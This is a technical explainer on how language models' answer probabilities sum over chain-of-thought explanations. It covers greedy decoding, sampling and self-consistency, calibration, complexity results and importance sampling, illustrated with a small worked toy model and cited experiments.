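# Marginalising over explanations in prompted reasoning, and its approximation by greedy decoding and self-consistency

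## How a model answers when its prompt contains explanations

Large language models often answer a hard question more accurately if they first write out their reasoning, which research papers variously call an explanation, rationale, reasoning path or chain of thought. A model can reach the same answer through many different explanations, so the total probability it assigns to an answer is the sum over all of them. Nobody can compute that sum for a model of realistic size. In practice, people approximate it. They either have the model write one explanation by always choosing the most likely next piece of text, or sample several outputs from the model's probabilities and return the most frequent answer.

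### One token at a time

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. A program then picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again to get new probabilities for the next token. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give an example in *Speech and Language Processing*, in which a toy model given the text "So long and thanks for" assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all" and 0.33 to "the".

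The probability of a whole output follows by multiplication. Let x stand for the prompt, including the question, and y₁, y₂, …, yₙ for the tokens of the output. Then

p(y₁, …, yₙ | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". This left-to-right product is exact because any probability distribution over sequences factors this way. Each factor depends on all the tokens before it, so an early token can change the probability of every later token, including those in the answer.

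For example, suppose a model's explanations have two steps. The first step is U, with probability 0.6, or V, with probability 0.4. If the first step is U, the second is U1 (0.4), U2 (0.3) or U3 (0.3). If the first step is V, the second is V1 (0.9) or V2 (0.1). Each second step determines the answer.

| First step | Second step | Answer | Probability of the whole output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
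| U | U1 | A | 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 |
| U | U2 | B | 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 |
| U | U3 | B | 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 |
| V | V1 | C | 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 |
| V | V2 | B | 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 |

The five products add up to 1 because the model has no other outputs. Each product is the joint probability, p(e, a | x), that the model writes explanation e and then answer a.

### Worked examples in the prompt

A model can learn a task through further training on thousands of examples, which changes its weights, the numbers that determine its predictions. With in-context learning, the weights stay the same, and the user instead puts a few solved examples in the prompt, adds a new question and lets the model continue the text. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, tested this systematically on GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights. They called it few-shot learning when the prompt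 held several examples (usually 10 to 100, as many as fitted), one-shot with a single example, and zero-shot with only an instruction. In the product formula, the examples are part of x, and every factor is conditioned on x, so the examples affect every factor.

A short arithmetic prompt with one solved example looks like this:

> Question: A baker fills 4 trays with 6 rolls each and sells 9 rolls. How many rolls are left? Answer: The answer is 15. Question: A bus carries 23 people. At a stop, 8 get off and 5 get on. How many people are on the bus now? Answer:

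A model that follows the pattern writes "The answer is" and a number. To ask for an explanation as well, the user adds one to the solved example and leaves the rest as it was:

> Question: A baker fills 4 trays with 6 rolls each and sells 9 rolls. How many rolls are left? Answer: 4 trays of 6 rolls make 24 rolls. After the sale, 24 − 9 = 15 rolls remain. The answer is 15. Question: A bus carries 23 people. At a stop, 8 get off and 5 get on. How many people are on the bus now? Answer:

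Now a likely continuation is "After 8 people get off, 23 − 8 = 15 remain. With 5 more there are 15 + 5 = 20. The answer is 20." The first two sentences are the explanation e, and 20 is the answer a. By the time the model computes probabilities for the answer, the text already contains "15 + 5 = 20", so the model mostly has to copy the 20.

Jurafsky and Martin note that in ordinary few-shot prompts, solved examples with wrong answers can still improve a model's results, apparently because they convey the task and the format. Errors in explanations seem to do more harm, at least on hard problems. In *Complementary Explanations for Effective In-Context Learning*, Ye, Iyer and colleagues (2022) deliberately corrupted the explanations in prompts. On grade-school maths problems, the OpenAI model text-davinci-002 scored 26.5% without explanations and 57.5% with correct ones, but only 16.5% when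 the examples contained wrong intermediate results. It scored 45.5% when the explanations kept the equations but not the connecting words. On a much easier task, joining the last letters of two words, it scored 99.5% with wrong intermediate results and 100% with correct ones.

### Explanation first or answer first

The solved examples also set the order in which the model writes. In explain-then-predict, the explanation comes before the answer, as in the bus example. In predict-then-explain, the model gives its answer and then a justification. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale on the Faithfulness* (2025) traces both orders to work by Camburu and colleagues in 2018, before few-shot prompting was common. The product formula shows how they differ:

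- explain-then-predict: p(e, a | x) = p(e | x) × p(a | x, e)
- predict-then-explain: p(a, e | x) = p(a | x) × p(e | x, a)

The probabilities also differ because each case uses a different prompt x, whose examples follow that case's order. The answer's probability depends on e in the first line but not in the second, where the model writes "20" or "21" before any explanation exists and cannot change it afterwards. Ye and Durrett (2022) make this point in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning* for a program that always takes the most likely token, and it also holds for one that samples tokens. An exception would be a method such as beam search, which keeps several partial outputs and ranks them by total probability, so an answer could be rejected because its explanation was improbable.

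Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested how the order of explanation and answer affects accuracy. They gave LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion weights, prompts with no explanation, prompts with the explanation after the answer, and prompts with the explanation before it. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

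| Task | No explanation | After the answer | Before the answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K (grade-school maths problems) | 6.5 | 6.1 | 14.3 |
| Joining the last letters of words | 5.8 | 0.0 | 77.5 |
| Tracking a coin through flips | 49.0 | 50.2 | 99.6 |
| Judging sentences about sport | 59.5 | 63.0 | 85.8 |

Extra length alone does not explain the gain. When the model had to precede its answer with a row of dots as long as the required equation, it scored 6.4% on GSM8K, about the same as with no explanation.

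Explanations in the prompt can still help a model that answers first, because they are part of x. On a synthetic reading task, Ye and Durrett found that text-davinci-002 scored 72.0% without explanations, 81.1% with predict-then-explain and 86.9% with explain-then-predict. More than half of the total gain therefore appeared even when the model's own explanation came too late to affect the answer. An experiment that compares only "explanations" with "no explanations" cannot separate the effect of the prompt's explanations from that of the model's own.

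Explaining first is not always the most accurate method either. On e-SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, Ye and Durrett measured 56.8% for the older InstructGPT model without explanations, 59.4% when it answered first and 41.8% when it explained first. Yu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Explanation-aware Soft Ensemble Empowers Large Language Model In-context Learning*, report a smaller gap between the two orders for Google's PaLM 2-S. Averaged over seven datasets of language inference and question answering, it scored 60.3% without explanations, 67.4% answering first and 64.9% explaining first. The formula allows for this, because if p(a | x, e) depends on e, a bad explanation can make the correct answer less likely, just as a good one can make it more likely. Yu and colleagues also tried sampling several outputs in the answer-first order. Accuracy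 fell, which they attributed to the predictions coming before the explanations and so being unable to benefit from them.

Newer models also give mixed results. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) compared few-shot prompts with and without explanations on six benchmarks and four instruction-tuned models (models further trained to follow instructions). Explanations often raised accuracy on classification tasks, but on maths problems their effect depended on the model and on who or what had written them.

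### Choosing the next token

The model supplies probabilities, and a separate rule called the decoding method turns them into text. The simplest method is greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step. In the small model above, with each step treated as one token, greedy decoding picks U over V, then U1 over U2 and U3, and returns A. It always gives the same output for the same prompt, but that output may not be the most probable one overall.

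Sampling picks the next token at random according to its probability. The small model would start with U in about six runs out of ten, and over many runs the frequency of each complete output would be close to its joint probability.

Temperature, written T, reshapes the distribution before sampling. The program divides every score by T before applying the softmax, which amounts to raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling so that the total is 1 again. A temperature below 1 favours the tokens that were already likely, and a temperature above 1 evens the odds. Suppose that the bus question has reached its last token, and that only three tokens are possible:

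| Token | T = 1 (unchanged) | T = 0.5 | T = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| 21 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| 15 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.19 |

Setting T = 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1. The squares are 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, which add up to 0.46, so the most likely token now has probability 0.36 / 0.46 ≈ 0.78. As T approaches 0, that token's probability approaches 1 and sampling becomes greedy decoding.

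Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities. With k = 2, the token 15 drops out of the T = 1 column, leaving 20 at 0.67 and 21 at 0.33.

Top-p (nucleus) sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities sum to at least a chosen value p. In the same column, p = 0.8 keeps two tokens and p = 0.5 keeps one. The number of tokens kept varies from step to step and is smaller when the model strongly favours one continuation.

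Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) proposed top-p sampling in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* because plain sampling often produced incoherent text. Each unlikely token is rarely sampled, but a vocabulary contains tens of thousands of them, so together they come up often enough to spoil a passage. Searching for high-probability text instead produced loops of repeated phrases. They tested open-ended writing, where variety is welcome. The requirements are different for a maths problem with one right answer, and both Wei and colleagues and Ye and Durrett used greedy decoding in their experiments.

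### From scratchpads to reasoning models

Prompting with explanations grew out of work on training. *Show Your Work* (Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, 2021) trained models to write intermediate steps in a "scratchpad" before giving a result. For 29 + 57, the scratchpad held the digit-by-digit addition with its carries. The training problems used numbers of up to eight digits. On nine- and ten-digit numbers, models without a scratchpad failed completely, while those with one improved with size. The method also helped without training. Given four solved examples in the prompt, a model with 137 billion weights evaluated 20.1% of polynomials correctly with a scratchpad, compared with 8.8% without one.

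Wei and colleagues extended the idea to ordinary language in January 2022 and named it chain-of-thought prompting. With eight hand-written examples, Google's PaLM, which has 540 billion weights, rose from 17.9% to 56.9% on GSM8K. Small models did no better or got worse. For example, a LaMDA version with 8 billion weights fell from 3.2% to 1.6%. Kojima and colleagues then found that the examples were unnecessary. Adding "Let's think step by step" before the answer was enough to draw out an explanation, as *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recounts in its later material.

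Developers have since trained models to write out their reasoning before they answer. Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, a 2025 guide for programmers, describes Claude models that write their reasoning in separate "thinking" blocks before the final answer. The sample request in the guide's current version is a question about prime numbers, with no solved example before it. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, a response can start with thinking blocks whose text the service omits by default, so users may not see the explanation.

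A reasoning model that writes e and then a still has p(e, a | x) = p(e | x) × p(a | x, e), whether the prompt or its training led it to explain, and whether or not anyone reads e. Users have less control over the decoding, however. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* says that Claude 5 Sonnet ignores any temperature, top-p or top-k setting in a request. A developer's table in the OpenAI forum thread *Request for Compatibility Matrix* lists most of OpenAI's reasoning models as not accepting these settings. Anyone who samples several answers from such a model has to use the provider's settings.

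## Why the answer's probability is a sum over explanations

Someone who asks the bus question wants a number, but a language model assigns probabilities to whole outputs. Different outputs can reach 20 by subtracting 8 and then adding 5, by adding 5 first, or by working out that the bus has lost three people overall. The probability of the answer 20 is the sum of the probabilities of all outputs that end in 20.

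### From whole outputs to answers

The sum follows from the product formula for tokens. We can split each output where the answer begins. In a few-shot prompt, the words "The answer is" can mark this point, and many reasoning models write a special marker at the end of their thinking. Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin (2026), in *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening*, call the split a parsing convention, since the model assigns its probability to the full sequence regardless of where a reader splits it. The token probabilities before the split multiply to p(e | x), and those after it multiply to p(a | x, e). These are the two parts of the explain-then-predict formula.

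One run produces one output. Different outputs therefore exclude each other, and the probabilities of those with the same answer add up:

m(a | x) = Σₑ p(e, a | x) = Σₑ p(e | x) × p(a | x, e)

Σₑ means "add up over every possible explanation e", and m(a | x) is the answer marginal, the total probability of answer a. Statisticians call e a latent variable because it is part of the probability model but nobody observes or scores it. *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (2023) describes this sum as an average of the probabilities that the explanations give the answer, with each explanation weighted by how likely the model is to write it.

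For the small model with five possible outputs, the whole calculation fits in a table.

| Answer | Outputs that end in it | Joint probabilities | Answer marginal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | U, U1 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| B | U, U2; U, U3; V, V2 | 0.18 + 0.18 + 0.04 | 0.40 |
| C | V, V1 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

B is the marginal mode, the answer with the largest marginal probability, but the most probable single output ends in C, and greedy decoding returns A.

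Moving the cut does not change these totals as long as the answer still comes after it. Suppose only the first step counts as the explanation. After U, the model answers A with probability 0.4 and B with probability 0.6. After V, it answers B with probability 0.1 and C with probability 0.9. The marginal probability of B is then 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.40, as before.

A model can word the same answer in different ways, such as "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris". *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) handles this with a function that assigns every output to a class of equivalent answers. It then sums the probabilities of all the strings in a class, so the total covers differences in wording as well as in reasoning. Other outputs contain no readable answer, for instance because they run into a length limit. *Test-Time Scaling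 in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives these a separate "invalid" label. Because some probability goes to that label, the marginals of the real answers add up to less than 1.

### How researchers wrote it down in 2022

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), which introduced self-consistency, describes the same operation in words, with the phrase "marginalize out the reasoning paths". Three other papers from that year write the sum as a formula, and all three state that they could not compute it.

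In *Maieutic Prompting*, Jung, Welleck and colleagues (2022) studied statements that are either true or false. They wrote that in ordinary prompting, the model's answer A is either "true" or "false", whichever is more probable given the question Q and the solved examples C. With explanations, it is the one with the higher integral of p(A | Q, E, C) × p(E | Q, C) over all explanations E. (Explanations are strings of tokens, so the integral is really a sum.) They called this intractable and said that earlier work had instead drawn one explanation and chosen the most probable answer given that explanation.

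In the small model, with the first step as the explanation, that substitute returns B whenever it draws U and C whenever it draws V. Over many runs, it returns B 60% of the time, C 40% of the time and never A. It therefore doesn't settle on the answer with the highest marginal probability, and its answer frequencies don't match the marginal probabilities.

Dohan, Xu and colleagues (2022) gave a more general version in *Language Model Cascades*, a position paper that treats prompted models as programs whose random variables are pieces of text. They called the explanation a "thought", T, and wrote the probability of an answer as the sum over T of p(A | Q, T) × p(T | Q). They said that summing over all possible strings is infeasible in practice, and that the most common approach was to search for the single most probable thought and use it in place of the whole sum, with self-consistency as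 a newer alternative. They added in a footnote that counting answers, as self-consistency does, is practical because most standard benchmarks have answers only a couple of words long.

Ye and colleagues defined the predicted answer as the a that maximises Σₑ p(a, e | q, C), where the sum runs over explanations e. They wrote that inference "ideally" requires this but that it is impractical, especially with large models, so they followed earlier work and used greedy decoding.

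The same sum appears in choosing prompts. Ye and Durrett (2023), in *Explanation Selection Using Unlabeled Data for Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, wanted to rank candidate explanations for a solved example by how probable they made the known answers to the other examples. That probability is a sum over every explanation the model might write, and they replaced it with the term for a single explanation. The resulting score helped on only some tasks. On a commonsense test, the best of eight combinations of explanations chosen by this score reached 80.2%, compared with 78.6% for the best of eight random combinations. On e-SNLI, the score did worse than random choice, 75.8% against 79.5%. The experiment does not show how much of that loss came from dropping the rest of the sum.

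### The argument for summing

All three 2022 papers covered the formula in a few lines before turning to approximations. Its rationale starts with how answers are marked. On a maths benchmark such as GSM8K, the marking program reads the final number and ignores the explanation. But the explanation comes first and affects the answer, so the model's probability of giving a particular number depends on all the explanations that could precede it. If the program gives one point for the right number and nothing for any other, the best guess by the model's own probabilities is the marginal mode.

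To see why, treat m(a | x) as the model's degree of belief that a is correct. The expected score of a guess a′ is then

Σₐ m(a | x) × (1 if a′ = a, otherwise 0) = m(a′ | x)

and the guess with the largest marginal has the highest expected score.

This is a special case of minimum Bayes risk decoding, which *It's MBR All the Way Down* (Bertsch, Xie and colleagues, 2023) traces to statistics and machine translation. The rule is to choose the output with the lowest expected loss or, equivalently, the highest expected gain. If the gain is 1 when whole outputs match, the rule picks the most probable single output. If the gain is 1 when answers match, regardless of their explanations, it picks the marginal mode.

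An exact match of the whole output is a strange target for long texts. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, objects that such a score cannot discriminate between outputs, because a text that differs from the target by one comma gets the same zero as nonsense. Arzhantsev and colleagues similarly object that methods that favour complete outputs with high probability make different derivations of the same answer compete, when together they are evidence of the model's support for that answer.

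The small model shows how much an answer's expected score depends on the marking scheme. The table gives these scores under four schemes, all computed from the same five outputs. In the second row, each answer's figure is for the most probable output that ends in that answer.

| Marking scheme | A | B | C | Best choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 point for the right answer | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.36 | B |
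| 1 point only if explanation and answer both match | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.36 | C |
| 1 point if right, minus 1 if wrong, 0 for "I don't know" | −0.52 | −0.20 | −0.28 | "I don't know" |
| 1 point if right, half a point for confusing A with C | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.48 | C |

### Where the argument fails

Some tasks also score the explanation. *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, a 2022 study of logical deduction, measured how often a model wrote a valid proof. To try self-consistency, the study sampled 40 explanations per problem, translated each into a sequence of logical steps, and added up a weight, based on token probabilities, for all the samples with the same steps. The sum therefore combined different wordings of the same proof, but not different proofs. On 100 problems that each required five deductions, 0.56 of the proofs were valid, which is not significantly different from the 0.545 under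 greedy decoding. In the small model, if U2 and U3 are two wordings of one argument, that argument has a total of 0.36, which ties with V1, so B loses its lead.

Predict-then-explain doesn't require a sum over explanations. The probabilities of the explanations that follow an answer add up to 1, so the answer's marginal probability is p(a | x), which a program with access to the token probabilities can read directly. Explain-then-predict wouldn't require the sum either if every explanation led to the same answer probabilities, because any one explanation would then give the marginal.

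Jung and colleagues read 100 outputs from GPT-3 and found a considerable number in which the explanation did not logically lead to the answer, or in which the model later rejected its own explanation. The sum over explanations is still needed, because even an illogical explanation can change the probability of the next token. But the finding weakens the idea that an answer with many explanations is supported by many good reasons.

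Some errors may also matter more than others. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out that most benchmarks award one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only help. They asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for one author's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Under the usual marking, guessing a date is still a better strategy than admitting ignorance.

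If a wrong answer loses c points and silence loses none, answering raises the expected score only when m(a | x) is greater than c / (1 + c). With a penalty of one point, that threshold is 0.5, and B's 0.40 is below it. Some mistakes may also be worse than others. In the last row of the table, C wins because it is nearly right whenever A is the truth. In both cases the marginals are still the right numbers to calculate with, but returning the answer with the largest one is no longer the best choice. Bertsch and colleagues recommend using as the gain the measure that will be used to evaluate the output, but warn that the chosen output will inherit that measure's biases. For example, using BLEU, a word-overlap score for translations, favours shorter sentences.

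A more serious difficulty is that m(a | x) describes what a model tends to write, but the argument treats it as a belief about what is true. Aboulalaâ stresses that a high probability indicates agreement with the training text. A common misconception can therefore be a very probable continuation.

Researchers can measure whether the probability a model gives its top answer matches how often that answer is correct. If the two match at every level of probability, the model is calibrated. For example, its top answers with a probability of 70% are correct 70% of the time. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this on mathematics and trivia questions, using models with 0.5 billion to about 70 billion weights. They sampled 50 responses to each question at temperature 1, grouped them by meaning and compared the largest group's share of the responses with how often its answer was correct. Base models, which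 have been trained only to predict text, were nearly always well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. When the same models wrote an explanation first, they were poorly calibrated on the mathematics questions. Models trained further to follow instructions were often overconfident, with or without explanations.

The proposed reason is that ordinary training corrects a model's confidence only if the model can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to reach each answer. It cannot do this on a hard maths problem, because it has not yet done the working. So the explanations that make a model more accurate also make the marginal probabilities of its answers less reliable as probabilities of being right.

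The argument can hold even when a model is fairly poorly calibrated. If answers are marked only right or wrong, the model needs only to give the right answer the largest marginal, whatever its size. Nakkiran and colleagues describe such a case on GSM8K, where base models that explained first were underconfident. The most frequent answer was almost always correct, but its share of the samples was well below 100%. Poor calibration matters more when deciding whether to answer at all, because that decision depends on the size of the marginal. If a model gives its largest marginal to a wrong answer, as a later section describes, summing over explanations does not help.

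Jung and colleagues used explanations without summing over them. They had the model explain why a statement might be true and why it might be false, questioned it about those explanations, and used a logic solver to find the set of truth values that best fitted the replies. On Com2Sense, a test of commonsense statements, an early GPT-3 model scored 58.1% with ordinary prompting, 61.4% with self-consistency and 72.5% with this method. The solver also used a second model trained to recognise contradictions, so part of the gain may have come from outside GPT-3. The result still suggests that a model's contradictions can hold useful information that a total for each answer leaves out.

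### An answer without an explanation

By the rules of probability, the probability of an answer is the sum of its joint probabilities with every possible explanation. Asking the model for the answer alone and reading off its probability need not give the same figure.

When a program makes the model answer at once, the probability it gives an answer differs from the sum over explanations. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses separate symbols for the two quantities. The model computes the first after a text with no explanation in it. If the rest of the prompt is the same, this is p(a | x, e) for an empty e, which is one factor in one term of the sum. That term adds almost nothing to the sum if the model would normally have written an explanation. If the prompt has changed too, for example because its solved examples no longer contain explanations,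 then x is different and the probability is not part of the sum. The small model's five joint probabilities therefore don't show what it would answer if it had to skip both steps.

Training does not guarantee that the two agree either. In *Why think step by step?*, Prystawski (2023) proved that they can differ in a simple case, where each variable in a chain depends on its neighbour and the training data only ever show a few neighbouring variables together. A model can learn the local links well from such data but estimate the relation between two distant variables badly, because it has never seen them together. Working through the variables in between reduces the bias in that estimate. In experiments with language models, the intermediate steps helped only when the training data had this local structure.

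Some models let users switch reasoning on and off, so answers with and without reasoning can be compared using the same weights. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, made this comparison with 74,944 samples on five benchmarks. On questions with an open-ended range of answers, reasoning reduced the number of distinct answers to between 0.43 and 0.65 times the number without it. The explanations changed the whole distribution of answers, including the wrong ones.

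### A single sample

Sampling from the answer marginal does not require computing the sum. Aboulalaâ shows that sampling each token in turn from the model's unaltered probabilities produces an exact draw from the joint distribution of complete outputs. Discarding the explanation leaves an exact draw from m(a | x). The small model returns A in 24% of such runs, B in 40% and C in 36%. Changing the temperature or applying top-k or top-p truncation would alter these shares.

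A single sample is therefore correct with probability m(a* | x), where a* is the correct answer. If several forms of the answer count as correct, Zhou and colleagues add up the marginals of those forms. The average of this probability over a benchmark is the expected accuracy of a model that answers each question once.

Another policy is to return the marginal mode, which here is B, instead of a single sample. If B is correct, the mode is always right, while one sample is right 40% of the time. If C is correct, the mode is always wrong, while one sample is right 36% of the time. Over many questions, the mode's gain over sampling depends on how often the correct answer has the most support.

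Suppose that every question in a large benchmark has three possible answers, with marginal probabilities 0.40, 0.36 and 0.24, and that these answers are correct on 40%, 36% and 24% of the questions respectively. Always returning the mode then scores 40%, and returning a single sample scores 0.40² + 0.36² + 0.24² ≈ 35%, about five points less. If the most probable answer were correct on every question, as it nearly was for the underconfident models on GSM8K, the mode would score 100% and a single sample 40%.

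## Why the sum cannot be computed, and what better estimates would need

The small model has five possible outputs, so a few additions give all its answer marginals. A real model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 50,000¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁷⁰, ways to fill 100 positions. Even finding the probability that a text ends in the word "love" requires adding up the probabilities of all the texts that end that way, as *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) points out. According to Boyd, Showalter and colleagues (2022) in *Predictive Querying for Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, the computation needed to find the exact probability of a token K steps ahead grows like V to the power K − 1, where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary.

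### Few strings matter, but still too many

Almost all of those strings are gibberish, and leaving them out would change the sum very little. Boyd and colleagues used this fact to adapt beam search. At each step, their search keeps the smallest set of partial outputs that covers a chosen share of the probability, and it then adds up the probabilities of the complete outputs it found. The total is a lower bound on the full sum, because the missing terms cannot be negative. If one answer's lead is larger than all the probability still uncollected, that answer must be the marginal mode and the search can stop.

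In the small model, the sum can't stop early. The four most probable outputs cover 96% of the probability but leave B and C tied at 0.36. Only the fifth output, with probability 0.04, puts B ahead.

For long explanations, the number of outputs needed to cover most of the probability depends on the distribution's total entropy H, which is the average of −ln p in nats, where p is the probability of an output. A typical output has a probability of roughly e⁻ᴴ, so it takes about eᴴ outputs.

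Suppose the entropy is 0.1 nats per token, which would make the text very predictable. A model has about this entropy if it gives one token 98% and another 2% at every step. Over 600 tokens the total is 60 nats, so there are about e⁶⁰, or 10²⁶, typical explanations. A computer that scored a billion of them per second would need more than three billion years. In the 98-to-2 case, the most likely output has a probability of 0.98⁶⁰⁰, about five in a million, and covering half of the probability takes more than 10²⁴ outputs.

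The objection holds for explanations that are short or nearly fixed. At 0.1 nats per token, a 50-token explanation has only about e⁵ ≈ 150 typical versions, and a program could sum over them. But reasoning models can write thousands of tokens, and at 3,000 tokens an entropy of 0.02 nats per token again gives a total of 60 nats.

### Why the paths never merge

A sum can have a huge number of terms and still be easy to compute. In a hidden Markov model, an unobserved state changes at each step with probabilities that depend only on the previous state, and each state produces a visible symbol. With 10 states and 100 steps, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible paths, but a program can sum over them with about 10,000 multiplications.

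This method, the forward algorithm, keeps a running total for each state of the probability of all the paths that have reached it. At each step, it multiplies each total by the probability of moving to each next state and the probability of producing the observed symbol there, then adds up the products for the same next state. It doesn't need to store how each path reached a state, because the route has no effect on what follows.

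If the small model had a third step that depended only on the answer reached so far, the same method would work. The program would add the probabilities of the three outputs that end in B, 0.18 + 0.18 + 0.04 = 0.40, and continue from that total.

A transformer, the kind of network behind most large language models, computes each token's probabilities from the whole prefix. "8 people get off" and "8 people leave the bus" mean the same thing, but they can give the next token slightly different probabilities. An exact computation therefore has to follow both, and every later choice of wording splits each of them again. If the entire prefix is treated as the state, there are as many states as prefixes, so none can be merged.

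### What the hardness results prove

There is probably no efficient algorithm that computes the sum for every model. Pachet and Roy (2026), in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, proved that computing the total probability of all outputs that end at a given length is #P-hard. That makes it at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula, and nobody knows an efficient general method for doing that. Their theorem covers models that have a compact description and next-token probabilities that a computer can calculate quickly.

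The proof uses a model that writes m random bits, one truth value for each of the m variables in a formula. If the values satisfy the formula, the model stops immediately. Otherwise, it writes one more token before stopping. The probability of stopping immediately is the number of solutions divided by 2ᵐ, so computing that probability would give the number of solutions.

The construction carries over to explanations if the model writes "yes" where it would have stopped at once, and "no" otherwise. The bits are then the explanation. For the formula "v₃ and (v₁ or v₂)", three of the eight possible explanations lead to "yes", and the marginal probability of "yes" is 3/8.

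Finding the marginal mode requires a search over answers in addition to the sum. Park and Darwiche (2011), in *Complexity Results and Approximation Strategies for MAP Explanations*, studied this combination in Bayesian networks, which specify the probability of each variable given a few others. They turned each task into a yes-or-no question about a threshold t.

| Question | Largest value in the small model | Complexity in Bayesian networks |
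| --- | --- | --- |
| Does any complete assignment have a probability above t? | 0.36 (ends in C) | NP-complete |
| Does one given marginal exceed t? | 0.40 (for B) | PP-complete |
| Does any marginal exceed t, after summing out the other variables? | 0.40 (B) | NP^PP-complete |

An NP problem involves searching for a solution that is easy to check, and a PP problem involves adding up the weights of many possibilities. In an NP^PP problem, checking each candidate in the search requires such a sum. Park and Darwiche also proved that if the number of candidates grows only polynomially with the size of the network, a program can test them one by one, so the sums are the only hard part. This is the case for multiple-choice questions, but open-ended questions also require a search over possible answers.

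People often use the most probable complete assignment as a substitute, but the values it gives the variables of interest are usually not the most probable values for those variables.

These are worst-case results for whole families of models, so they do not prove that the sum is hard for one particular model and the bus question. *Exact Decoding on Latent Variable Conditional Models is NP-Hard* (2014) proved hardness for a simpler family, in which the hidden variables form a chain, and gave a fast exact method that works when most of the probability falls on a few candidates.

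A model's vocabulary usually allows many ways to split the same text into tokens. In *Where is the signal in tokenization space?*, Geh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proved that summing over all of them is #P-hard. In most of the cases they tested, however, the standard split had nearly all the probability, so that one term closely approximated the sum. A distribution over 600-token explanations with 60 nats of entropy has no such dominant term.

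The results also do not rule out sampling. Park and Darwiche proved that even approximating the largest marginal to within a given factor is NP-hard. Sampling gives a weaker guarantee, that the absolute error is small. If a formula with 100 variables has a single solution, the marginal for "yes" is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and an estimate from a thousand samples will almost certainly be zero. Zero is not within any factor of the true value, but it is accurate enough to show that "no" is the likelier answer.

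### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws explanations from a distribution q of the user's choice, called the proposal, and corrects for the difference with weights:

m(a | x) = Σₑ p(e, a | x) = Σₑ q(e) × [p(e, a | x) / q(e)]

The marginal probability of the answer a is therefore the average of p(e, a | x) / q(e) over explanations e drawn from q. This requires only that q give some probability to every explanation that can lead to a.

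The table applies this to answer B in the small model, using two proposals. One gives the three explanations equal probability. The other is the posterior, p(e | x, a), the probability of each explanation given that the answer is B.

| Explanation | p(e, B given x) | Equal q | Weight | Posterior q | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| U, U2 | 0.18 | 1/3 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| U, U3 | 0.18 | 1/3 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
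| V, V2 | 0.04 | 1/3 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

When explanations are drawn with equal probability, the weights average 0.40, but a single draw gives 0.54 or 0.12. When they are drawn from the posterior, every draw gives exactly 0.40, so the variance is zero and one sample is enough. This follows from the definition of the posterior as p(e, a | x) / m(a | x). But that definition includes m(a | x), which is the number the user wants to find.

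Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023) explain in *Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models* that a finished explanation and answer are easy to score, but sampling an explanation from the posterior is hard. It requires knowing, at each token, how likely every possible continuation is to reach the answer.

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that under fairly general conditions an imperfect proposal needs roughly eᴰ samples. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the proposal from the target, the average of ln(target / proposal) under the target. When estimating a single answer's probability with small relative error, the target is the posterior over explanations given that answer. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) points out that Chatterjee and Diaconis's full theorem also depends on how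 widely the log weights vary, and derives a simpler necessary and sufficient condition.

For ordinary samples from the model itself, D is ln(1 / m(a | x)), so the required number of samples is about 1 / m(a | x). That is 2.5 for B and a million for an answer with a probability of one in a million. A specially built proposal can easily require more. If it differs from the posterior by an average of only 0.05 nats per token, D is 30 nats over 600 tokens, and the required number is about 10¹³. Importance sampling is therefore of little use for answers the model already gives often, which are the candidates for the marginal mode. It is more useful for rare answers, such as the correct answer to a question the model nearly always gets wrong.

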